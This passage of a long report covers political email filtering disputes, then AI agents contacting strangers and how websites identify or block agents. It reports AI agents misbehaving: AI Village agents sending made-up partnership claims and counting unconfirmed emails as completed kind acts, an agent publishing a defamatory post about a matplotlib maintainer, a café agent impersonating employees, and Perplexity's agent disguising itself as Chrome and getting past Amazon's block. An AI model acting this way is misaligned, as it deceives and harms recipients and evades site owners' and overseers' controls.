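The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, the complaint cited the North Carolina experiment and alleged that Gmail had sent the RNC's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Google replied that the RNC had not signed up for the pilot.

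A federal judge dismissed the case, calling the allegation of bad faith "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). The Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate Republican complaint.

In January 2026 the appeals court agreed with the judge. The RNC had argued that Google was a common carrier with a duty to carry its mail. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit doubted that an email provider was comparable to a common carrier. Even if it was, the judges wrote, filtering was a service that Google provided to Gmail's users, and the RNC did not claim to be one. They also thought that a duty of care towards senders might deter useful filtering.

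The decision is not binding precedent, and it did not consider what claims a Gmail user could bring. But it leaves blocked senders dependent on recipients to object. Goldman finds the evidence of partisan bias unconvincing in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, and thinks Republican emails probably resembled spam more often.

### WinRed's appeals to SURBL and Gmail

By the time the appeals court ruled, Republicans had a new complaint. In the summer of 2025, Gmail was putting a red warning on emails that linked to WinRed, the party's main fundraising platform. Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, raised this with Google on 30 June.

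On 28 August 2025, the chairman of the FTC warned in a letter to the head of Google's parent company that blocking Republican messages while delivering similar Democratic ones might be an unfair or deceptive practice (Ferguson, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, 2025). The letter relied largely on press reports and made no finding. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) notes that the letter did not announce an investigation and that Google denied any political bias.

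People who track spam offered another explanation. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs spamtraps, was receiving far more mail from WinRed than from ActBlue, the equivalent Democratic platform. The blocklist operator SURBL saw the same pattern in its traps and had listed some of WinRed's domains. Its chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, said that the messages' content was irrelevant and that the senders had probably bought address lists.

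This evidence is directly relevant to how a filter would judge WinRed, unlike the comparison of similar messages in the 2020 experiment. It isn't conclusive, because Li and colleagues got 14 blocklists, including SURBL, to list innocent servers. But nothing suggests that anyone did this to WinRed, and two separate sets of traps showed the same pattern. Krebs on Security wrongly attributes the 2022 study to political consultants rather than university researchers.

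Gmail had been using SURBL's data, so WinRed had to deal with both. Some of the details come from a New York Post article that Horton (2025) reposted.

| | SURBL | Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Dijkxhoorn says he suggested likely causes; the email promising removal did not explain the listing | After weeks of messages, support staff said Gmail considered WinRed's links suspicious |
| Result | SURBL agreed on 20 August to remove WinRed | Google stopped using SURBL's data after a newspaper contacted it |
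| Usual way back | Entries on the lists that Li and colleagues tested expired after 7 to 30 days | A bulk sender can request help again after seven days with complaints below 0.3% |

SURBL's route was more direct, since WinRed could contact the people responsible for the listing. Dijkxhoorn says WinRed showed no interest in the causes he suggested and replied only that SURBL was interfering in elections. The outcome is hard to interpret because SURBL dropped the listing without either a fix from WinRed or a statement that the listing was a mistake. Neither organisation gave WinRed a reasoned decision from someone independent.

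The case also shows how much influence a blocklist can have inside a private filter. SURBL's data had been shaping what Gmail's users saw. Yet in the bounce messages that Li and colleagues studied, SURBL appeared as the reason for refusing mail at only 84 domains, so an outsider going by that count would have thought it almost irrelevant.

Economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell later estimated that spam filtering had cost Republicans 142,126 donations worth $117 million, according to *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026). They found that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal among users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025. Their total also includes an earlier drop among Outlook users. It averages about $823 per donation, which is high for a first online gift unless the total includes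 later ones.

The estimate assumes that filtering caused the drop. If it did, the filters kept mail from many people who would have responded to it, which was a mistake from those recipients' point of view. But the number of donors doesn't measure how many other recipients were glad not to get the emails. Because the drop occurred at all three providers, a political decision by Google is a less likely explanation than something about the mail or the data the filters used.

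### Gmail's Verified Sender Program

Google brought back the exemption on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Candidates, parties and other political committees can now join the Verified Sender Program if they have registered with an election authority. NGP VAN's *Gmail Verified Sender Program* explains that the 2022 pilot covered only federal committees, while the new programme also covers state and local ones. Charities and advocacy groups cannot join, even if they campaign on the same issues.

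A committee must prove its identity, authenticate its mail and keep its complaint rate below 0.3%, averaged over 14 days. *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) reports that members' mail avoids the usual spam filtering and that Google can suspend members who break the rules. Recipients can still unsubscribe, block a sender or report a message as spam. The mailing company Mailgun disputes that this is a bypass, arguing in *Verified, not invited* that the programme only requires what good senders already do. Spam Resource (2026) also considers the conditions a reasonable start on paper.

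The programme can be seen as a correction, because delivering the mail lets recipients judge it themselves. Few can do that while Gmail files most copies as spam. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, told The New York Times that the result might show whether party emails had suffered from bias or were simply badly run.

The 0.3% limit on complaint rates is a weak test of whether people want the mail. A committee that reaches a million inboxes can receive 2,900 complaints and stay within the limit, even if many more people delete the message in annoyance. If Google averages the daily rates, a committee could have a rate of 1.5% on one day and 0.2% on each of the other thirteen days in a two-week period, and still average 0.29%.

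Under the programme, people who don't want the mail have to unsubscribe from each committee, whereas before, supporters had to look for mail that went to spam. CAN-SPAM does not cover political email, so people who unsubscribe depend on Google to make the committees comply. A lawsuit described by Krebs on Security gives some reason to doubt that all the committees would. In it, a Utah family alleges that the RNC and WinRed kept texting from new numbers after repeated requests to stop.

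Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, called the programme "a VIP lane for campaigns" and suspected that Google was giving in to Republican pressure. Google said its aim was to connect people with emails they wanted. Some Democrats also worried about "scam PACs", political committees that spend little of what they raise on campaigns but can prove their identity as easily as honest ones.

The eligibility rules are the best evidence that the programme favours powerful senders. If Google only wanted to correct mistakes, it could offer the same treatment to any verified sender with few complaints. But a lamp shop with a complaint rate of 0.05% and a charity that draws no complaints must still go through the ordinary filter. Political committees probably lose some wanted mail to that filter, and the programme will restore it, but they got this remedy after years of public pressure. The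 choir with the misfiled messages has no comparable programme to join.

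## AI agents that write to strangers, and how recipients responded

Receivers developed their rules for senders who mail nearly the same message to huge numbers of people. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents began writing to strangers. They sent far fewer messages than those senders and often wrote each one for a single reader. Some recipients complained, others published the messages, and several software projects wrote rules about what agents may send them.

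### Emails to charities and game journalists

The best-documented messages come from AI Village, an experiment that the non-profit Sage started in April 2025. Sage gives a group of AI agents a goal, and each agent pursues it with its own computer and Gmail account. Sage publishes the agents' actions and group chat, so outsiders can check how much people intervened.

In October 2025 the agents in the AI Village had the goal of reducing global poverty. They built a web page for checking which benefits a person could claim and emailed more than 50 charities about it. None replied, according to AI Digest, the Sage project that runs the Village. In November the agents sent more than 120 emails to promote a daily puzzle game. Both counts come from summaries written by an AI model. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's review for AI Digest, gives a higher total of about 300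 attempted emails. Most contained made-up claims about partnerships with charities or the game's success. Only dozens arrived, because the agents sent the rest to addresses that did not exist.

A commercial mailer with so many bounces would soon have had a bad reputation with receivers. But the charities said nothing, so the staff were under no pressure from them and kept allowing unsolicited email until better-known people complained the following month.

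### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 22 December 2025 the staff asked the agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could that week, counting an act only if the recipient confirmed that it was welcome. Several agents emailed thanks to programmers and teachers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that they instead counted an email once Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and the email was in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day the tally had reached 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

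Some of the notes discouraged replies, even though the agents needed confirmation. *Tagged for OEG Connect* shows one, sent to OE Global, an open education organisation, that ended with "No reply needed". The person who posted it there was more curious than angry, and wondered what it meant for a language model to express appreciation and sign off "Warmly".

Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, was furious when an AI agent emailed him several paragraphs of praise. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the incident from the published records of the project behind the agent. The agent, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.5, found a code change by Pike on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It added ".patch" to the page's address, which reveals the author's email address even if his profile hides it. Six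 minutes later, it had sent the email and recorded the act as complete.

Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, answered the note he received with "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, told the agents that spamming people was not kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

The notes disclosed that an AI system had written them, but they carried the model's name, and Willison saw people blame its developer, Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. An agent can disclose that it is an AI and still leave the recipient unsure who it is acting for.

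On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents had already begun preparing contributions to other people's software instead, and 37 minutes later the staff barred those too. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. He thought the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents first wrote to charities. He still defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals, according to Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*.

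In April 2026 the staff began requiring agents to get approval before contacting strangers. An agent must submit the recipient's name and the text, and the staff approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents often overestimated this value or ignored it. Agents need no approval to answer people who write first.

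The system relies on agents obeying it. Willison pointed out about the earlier ban that an agent with a web browser could open another email account. Approval also slows agents down. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists slow approvals among the obstacles to a 2026 charity campaign that raised $510, compared with $1,984 the year before. But human viewers had helped with the earlier campaign, so the difference can't be attributed to slow approvals alone.

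Some people were glad to hear from the Village's agents. In June 2025, an agent looking for help with an event described Schiavo as its "PRIMARY HOPE". Schiavo admits in *PRIMARY HOPE* to being flattered and sending three offers of help within 24 hours. A ban on first contact would have prevented that exchange as well as the email to Pike.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code by submitting a "pull request", which a maintainer reviews. AI tools had made these proposals much easier to produce but no quicker to check. The project therefore required every contribution of new code to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

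In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request under this rule. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it in the public discussion of its request. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

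The agent complained that Shambaugh had judged the author and not the code. In a second post, Shambaugh explained that he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change himself, because he hoped a newcomer would learn from it and stay. A correct answer from an agent would have defeated that purpose. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too unreliable to justify the change, whoever wrote it.

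It is unclear how much the agent acted on its own. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers, and Willison (2026) noted that its owner could easily have told it to write the attack. The owner came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner denied starting the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" that should not "stand down". When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually told it to respond without checking first, according to a copy of the owner's statement in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

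Shambaugh believes this account, though nobody can check it. Either way, the owner left the agent running for six days after the attack. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A company that received a complaint would have had only part of the record.

Spammers often tried to evade the people who blocked them, and some sued. MJ Rathbun's attack was a much easier way to retaliate. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post instead of reading his. A volunteer who expects such attacks may hesitate to enforce a rule.

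### The café in Stockholm

In spring 2026 Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge of it. The company told the agent to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. The agent arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits and advertised for staff. In its first two weeks the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700.

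The agent also made work for people outside the company. It sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY". Its first application to the police for outdoor seating included a sketch it had generated, which the police sent back. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

Willison (2026) objected that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and wanted a human to approve any outgoing action that affects others. Suppliers and officials are less able than Pike or van Rossum to refuse contact. A supplier wants the café's orders, even if some need correcting, and the police can hardly ignore a permit application just because software filled it in.

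Authentication would not have exposed the impersonation. If the café's agent and its employees all wrote from the café's domain, their emails would pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC equally well.

### Sales pitches from iLands

iLands is a platform whose agents can have their own email addresses, research people on the web and write to them, provided that they have the necessary permissions. On 31 August 2026 the founder of a software company, DB Pro, published two pitches that had arrived after he mentioned his product on a technology forum. An iLands agent called Razzlo was offering research on his competitors for $20, to be ready in 48 hours. The other email came from an agent representing a company called Organ. Both agents disclosed that they were AI.

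In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes a more elaborate pitch from 8 September. An iLands agent named Christopher had found Kgomo's publishing tool, Caveat, on the same forum. The agent argued that Kgomo had named the wrong competitor for Caveat, offered to sell a short memo on the subject, and added that "no is a complete answer".

Kgomo found the argument specific enough to deserve some thought, but could not tell whether a person had ordered, planned or checked the email. Christopher was open about being an AI, but that did not make clear who would be responsible for the exchange if Kgomo replied.

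Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* reports that other agents have written to researchers who study AI consciousness. Kgomo reproduces a message to the philosopher Toby Ord from a self-described AI journalist asking about agents that email researchers for help or money. A screenshot of such a message cannot prove that an agent wrote it.

Nobody has measured how many such messages agents send. Kgomo points out that an estimate would need delivery records covering a defined period. The known cases come from people who publish what happens to them, several of whom are famous among programmers. Recipients who deleted a pitch, gladly bought the memo, or mistook an undisclosed agent for a human left no public trace. The cases therefore show that agents can cause these problems, but not how often they do, whether the number of incidents is growing, or whether human salespeople behave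 any better.

### How software projects responded

Open-source projects have gone further than most email recipients in writing rules for agents. Their maintainers can do so easily because they both control where contributions arrive and have to read them. Because they have both roles, their rules come closer to what Johnson and colleagues called congruence than an employer's spam filter does.

The strictest rule is a ban on autonomous agents. Scientific Python, a community of research software projects, publishes model policies that others can copy, including a version with this ban for projects with little time for reviewing. The ban covers comments and security reports as well as code, and maintainers may close a suspected AI contribution without explanation. People may still use AI for translation or grammar. According to Scientific Python's guide, nvim-tree, a file browser for a text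 editor, has a fairly similar policy and reviews human contributions first.

Other projects require disclosure. Pigweed's *AI usage* (2026) reproduces the rules of Google's benchmark library, which allow AI but require contributors to declare every use of it in every contribution. Any visible interaction with the project counts as a contribution, including a comment. Scientific Python's milder policy template allows only humans to sign off on changes and adopts the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" label, which names the AI tool and model.

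Projects have also tried vouching. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch, which lets a project refuse contributions from anyone a trusted person has not approved. Projects can also share their lists of trusted and rejected people. The system resembles the introductions that Johnson and colleagues imagined for email, and it has the same drawback that an honest newcomer who knows nobody has no one to vouch for them.

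The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, removed a financial incentive instead. They had been paying people who reported security flaws, and were receiving large numbers of worthless reports, many written with AI. They stopped the payments at the end of January 2026, including those to careful researchers. In terms of the spammer's break-even sum, this reduced the income from a successful message to zero.

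| Response | Example | What the maintainers must be able to check | Who may lose out wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Scientific Python's strict model policy | Whether an agent wrote the contribution | People whose work looks like AI output |
| Disclosure | Google's benchmark library | Whether the contributor admitted using AI | Honest contributors, if reviewers distrust the label |
| Vouching | Ghostty | Whether a trusted person approved the contributor | Newcomers without contacts |
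| No payment | curl | Nothing about the author | Skilled researchers who relied on the reward |

Bans and disclosure rules work best against contributors who are honest or careless. MJ Rathbun's profile made it fairly obvious that it was an agent, but an agent with an ordinary name and no website might have had its code reviewed. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* observes that some agents also post to sites whose rules already forbid AI contributions. Maintainers save time by closing suspected AI work without giving a reason, but a human they wrongly suspect then has nothing specific to contest.

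### What existing spam rules catch

Email's rules fit these cases poorly, because most of them look for bulk mail, advertising or a forged domain.

| Messages | Unsolicited and bulk? | Advertising under CAN-SPAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to charities and game journalists | Probably, if recipients got much the same pitch | Doubtful for a free benefits checker, less so for a game |
| Christmas thank-you notes | Debatable | No |
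| Attack on Shambaugh | No, it was a blog post | No |
| The café's emails to suppliers and officials | No | No |
| iLands pitches | Impossible to tell from one copy | Yes |

The thank-you notes show why "bulk" is hard to apply to AI agents' messages. The agents sent many notes for one purpose, as bulk mailers do. But a letter praising Pike for Go would make no sense to anyone else, so it does not meet Spamhaus's technical test. Applying a rule like Usenet's on reworded copies would require comparing the purposes of messages that share hardly any sentences, and no single recipient sees more than one.

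Volume limits would not have helped either, because ten agents sending a few dozen emails a day each are far below the 5,000 a day at which Gmail's stricter rules start. Limits on complaint rates are more promising. If the agents had sent 300 notes at Christmas, a figure chosen for illustration, the three known objectors would have been 1% of recipients, more than three times Gmail's limit. But Gmail would not have counted objections sent by email, such as van Rossum's and Abramov's.

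CAN-SPAM covers an American pitch like Razzlo's, but it is an opt-out law, so it allows the first message. A recipient who says no to Christopher may still hear from Razzlo. The two use the same platform, but it is unclear whether the law would treat them as one sender for that reason.

Kgomo distinguishes whether an observation is relevant, whether the recipient invited it and whether the sender respects a refusal. Christopher's email was relevant, but Kgomo had not asked for it. Canada's opt-in law does not always separate relevance from consent, since it can infer consent when a business has published its address and the message concerns its work. That exception is reasonable when a salesperson needs half an hour to study each business, but it protects recipients much less when software can study thousands in a day.

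### When useful messages add up

An obvious advertisement takes about two seconds to delete, so deleting forty takes 80 seconds. A pitch like Christopher's takes longer because the reader has to consider whether it is right. At three minutes each, forty such pitches would take two hours.

They could waste her time even if each one, taken alone, would have been worth reading. Suppose that a developer launches a product, and that any one agent's advice about her competitors would save her 30 minutes of research. The agents have all read the same websites, so the later emails repeat the first. If she reads n emails, her net gain in minutes is

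30 − 3n.

| Emails read | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 27 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 120 | 30 | –90 |

These figures are invented, and the result would be better if each email contained something new. Even then, with an hour a day for such mail, she could read only 20 messages. Any others would go unread or take time from her other work, however good they were.

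Senders have little reason to stop at ten. If finding a prospect and writing the pitch costs 10 cents and producing the research costs $1, a sender charging Razzlo's price of $20 would make $19 on each sale before the cost of the pitches, and would break even at one sale per 190 emails. Storm's pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12.4 million emails, so an agent's owner would have to choose recipients far more carefully than a botnet's owner did. But the sender could still break even if 189 people read a plausible pitch and turned it down for each one who bought. If a pitch cost one cent, about 1,900 people could turn it down for each buyer.

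Even if a human approves each message, as AI Village now requires, a developer could still receive emails from forty different owners' agents. Each owner could ask whether the email offered her substantial value and honestly answer yes, because none would know about the other thirty-nine. Only the developer and her mailbox provider can see all forty.

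## How websites identify, rate and block AI agents

The woman's agent may not need to email all twenty removal firms, because it can read some firms' prices and fill in booking forms on their websites. A website's owner is in much the same position as a mail receiver, because the web server receives every request and can answer or refuse it. Since 1994, owners have been able to ask automated programs to stay away, but most of the tools for enforcing that request are only a few years old.

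### robots.txt

In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that website owners state their wishes in a file called robots.txt, which automated programs would read first. The file names programs and the parts of the site they should avoid. If a removal firm writes "User-agent: ExampleBot" and, on the next line, "Disallow: /prices/", it is asking ExampleBot not to read its price list. The IETF published the format as a proposed standard in 2022 and warned that the rules do not control access, so the server will still send the price list if ExampleBot requests it.

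Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University tested in 2025 whether bots obey robots.txt by posting progressively stricter versions of the file. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely read the file at all. TollBit, a company that sells AI firms access to websites, found that the share of AI bot requests that fetched pages disallowed by robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about such bots, but the true share may be higher because it could count only the bots it recognised.

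Koster wrote the rules for crawlers, which work through huge numbers of pages on their own schedule. An agent that opens one page because its user asked for it is more like a web browser, and browsers have never checked robots.txt. Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, say their programs generally ignore the file when a user requests a page. The removal firm's request may therefore stop a search engine but have no effect on the woman's agent.

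### Cloudflare's blocks and the delisting of Perplexity

Many websites leave enforcement to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the web. Visitors to these sites connect to Cloudflare's machines, which can refuse a request before it reaches the site's own server. Cloudflare judges each request by its IP address, the name the program gives, and patterns in how the program connects.

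In July 2024 Cloudflare gave all its customers a switch for blocking AI crawlers. A year later it began asking the owners of new websites whether to allow these crawlers, which it blocks by default. Owners can change the setting, just as a mail server's administrator could stop using the RBL. But most people keep defaults, so Cloudflare's choice probably determines whether AI crawlers are blocked on many small sites whose owners have no strong opinion.

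Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots, which its customers' settings usually let through. On 4 August 2025 it removed Perplexity from the list. Customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them. Cloudflare tested this by registering new domains that no search engine had indexed and telling all bots to stay away. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about these sites, it answered with details from their pages.

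Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another program fetched the pages disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare estimated this hidden traffic at three to six million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken an assistant for a crawler, since the assistant fetched pages only when users asked about them. It also said that most of the hidden traffic came from other customers of Browserbase, a service that runs web browsers for AI agents, and that Perplexity made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it.

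Cloudflare's experiment shows that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had refused all bots. It does not refute Perplexity's first argument, because Cloudflare's staff were users asking about those pages. But that argument does not explain why Perplexity's assistant would present itself as Chrome if it had nothing to hide. The traffic figures are harder to assess because both companies relied on records that outsiders could not check. Perplexity could publish its objections but had no independent body to appeal to.

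### One signed request

The dispute over Browserbase arose because websites had no reliable way to tell whose program was visiting. Any program can identify itself as Chrome, and many customers of a cloud service may share an IP address. Web Bot Auth addresses this with signatures, much as DKIM does for email. Suppose the woman's agent, which comes from a company that owns agent.example, visits removals.example.

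1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard location on agent.example.
2. The agent requests the removal firm's price list. In one header it names agent.example as the place to find the key. In another it lists the parts of the request that it is signing, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. It signs this information with the secret key and adds the signature in a third header.
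4. The firm's server, or Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The server then applies its own policy. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it can read or refuse it.

A valid signature proves that someone with agent.example's secret key signed a request to removals.example, and that the signature has not expired. It does not identify the woman or show what she told the agent to do. In its simplest form, it covers the name of the website but not the page or anything the agent types into a form. A firm that wanted proof of a booking would need a signature that covers the booking itself.

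The underlying signature format has been a proposed IETF standard since February 2024. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote early drafts of the rules for using it with bots, and the IETF set up a working group on them in 2025. As with DMARC, large companies acted before the rules were finished. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents" for programs that act on users' instructions, and its first members included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Browserbase. In October, Visa announced a payment scheme that builds on the same signatures to help shops recognise agents that have come to buy something.

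### Charging for access

A site that can identify a program can also charge its operator for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", which uses 402 "Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers had reserved decades earlier. The site answers a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler either repeats the request with an offer to pay or leaves. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site's owner.

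A charge per page costs a bulk reader far more than someone whose agent is running a single errand. Email postage was based on the same idea. If removal firms charged one cent a page and the agent read three pages from each of twenty firms, the woman would pay 60 cents. A company that copied a million pages at that rate would pay $10,000.

Payment is also easier to arrange than it was for email, because both sides already communicate through software. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets an agent pay a server in digital dollars and immediately retry its request. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) examined one payment system that uses x402 on Base, a blockchain, or shared public ledger. By 1 September 2026, the system had recorded 432,913 payments, with a median of about an eighth of a cent.

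Those payments came to $130,171. About $104,000 of that moved on one day in December 2025, and much of it was the same money passing between accounts. The number of monthly payments peaked at 240,098 in March 2026 and fell to 1,098 in August. Other systems handle many more payments. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026. Neither count separates payments for reading web pages from payments for data or computing, so the counts show that agents can pay small sums automatically but not that websites earn much from these payments.

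### Amazon v. Perplexity

The removal firms do not know the woman when her agent arrives, but at a shop where she has an account, the agent is acting for one of the shop's own customers. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns the second situation.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. A customer can log in to Amazon through Comet and tell the agent to find and buy a product. Perplexity said that the agent acted only on the customer's instructions, that it should have the same permissions as the customer, and that her password stayed on her device.

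Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar state law. It complained that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts after Amazon told it to stop, and had disguised its agent's visits as those of a person using Chrome. Amazon did not deny that the customers had chosen the agent. According to Amazon, it put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity released an update within a day that got past it. Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and to respect a shop's decision about whether to admit them.

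On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and thought Amazon would probably win. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and to destroy the data it had collected there. About a week later the Ninth Circuit temporarily suspended the injunction. Both orders apply only while the case continues, so neither settles whether Perplexity broke the law.

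Chesney's reasoning follows an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users had given it permission to access their Facebook accounts. The judges held that this permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told Power to stay out. They compared Power to someone who carries a shotgun into a bank to open a friend's safe-deposit box. The bank can turn him away even though the friend gave him the key.

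On this view, a site's owner may refuse an agent that a customer chose, at least where the agent has to log in and the owner has clearly said no. In a 2022 case about public LinkedIn profiles, however, the Ninth Circuit thought that collecting information anyone could see probably did not violate the same hacking law. A removal firm could still block the woman's agent from its public price list, but it would have trouble using that law against an agent that read the list anyway. A claim for trespass to chattels would require harm to the firm's computers.

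The bank comparison is less convincing when the agent isn't dangerous. Amazon argued that Comet created security risks and a worse shopping experience, which would be good reasons to refuse it. But Amazon also earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore, and it has competing agents. One of its own shopping agents, Buy for Me, orders products from other shops' websites for Amazon's customers. When small retailers objected in early 2026 that they had never agreed to this, Amazon told them they could opt out. Amazon was thus asking other shops to accept an opt-out rule for its agent while seeking the right to exclude Perplexity's.

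Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that websites also block agents as a first step in negotiating who gets paid, and mentions talks between Amazon and Meta in late November 2026 over Meta's Muse agent.

### Google's rule for Gmail data

Google is about to impose a similar condition on agents that work inside people's mailboxes. On 24 November 2026 it announced that, from 1 February 2027, AI agents must reach Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other Workspace services through Google's own agent servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents may also use Google's command-line tool. Until now, many agents have used the same programming interface as ordinary apps.

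*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) describes a rule that covers any tool that "is or is driven by" an AI agent. That probably includes a short script someone writes to have a model summarise her own inbox. Google also forbids developers to disguise an agent as something else, and can cut off the tool's access or suspend the developer's account. An agent that keeps using the old interface will break the terms and get only the lowest usage allowance. A program without AI, such as a nightly backup, can keep using the old interface.

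The new route offers less than the old one. Through the public Gmail server, an agent can search, read and file mail and write a draft, but it cannot send, reply, forward or edit a draft it has already written. Google reserves those functions for partners and, according to Smith, has not explained who qualifies. Anthropic's connector for Claude is already advertised as able to send and forward mail.

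If the woman's agent comes from a small developer and uses her Gmail account through the public server, it can draft the twenty enquiries, but she has to send each one herself. That may be good for the removal firms, because a person would see every message before it went out. An agent from a favoured partner could send all twenty by itself. Whether Google's limit on unsolicited messages applies therefore depends on the developer's relationship with Google rather than on whether the firms want the mail.

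Google has legitimate concerns about security. When it introduced new usage limits in May 2026, it cited the risks of abuse and of unintentionally letting large amounts of data leave its services. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents the servers as part of a set of controls for companies that use AI agents. The terms also let Google bar developers from keeping an index or profile built from someone's mail for more than 30 days. This protects people who wrote to a Gmail user and never agreed to let an AI company store their words. But the limit also makes it harder for rivals of Gemini, the assistant Google sells, to remember last year's contracts.

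Heavy users will also have to pay. Billing starts on 1 April 2027, according to Touil (2026) in *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027*, and Parekh puts the price at 10 to 50 cents per 1,000 requests. At that rate, a developer whose assistant made 10,000 chargeable requests a month would pay $1 to $5 a month. The charge is too small to deter an agent whose pitches cost ten cents each to prepare. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from developers and business customers, who complained that the rule could make it harder to build agents.

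### When honesty gets an agent blocked

Amazon and Google both want agents to identify themselves, but doing so makes an agent easier to block. If Comet had identified itself to Amazon, Amazon could have blocked it without building a special barrier. Google's classification starts with a box that developers tick if their software uses AI. A developer who ticks it has to use the more limited interface, while one who leaves it blank keeps the fuller one until Google notices.

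In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published a letter, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, whose writer claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. The writer said that it declared this wherever it posted, and that websites had refused it exactly as they refused bots that hid what they were. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an AI, Schneier replied "Possibly", adding that the letter read like AI writing. One sender's account of its own failures is weak evidence of how websites behave in general. But if websites do treat both kinds of agent alike, agents have less reason to disclose what they are, whether a person or an AI wrote the letter.

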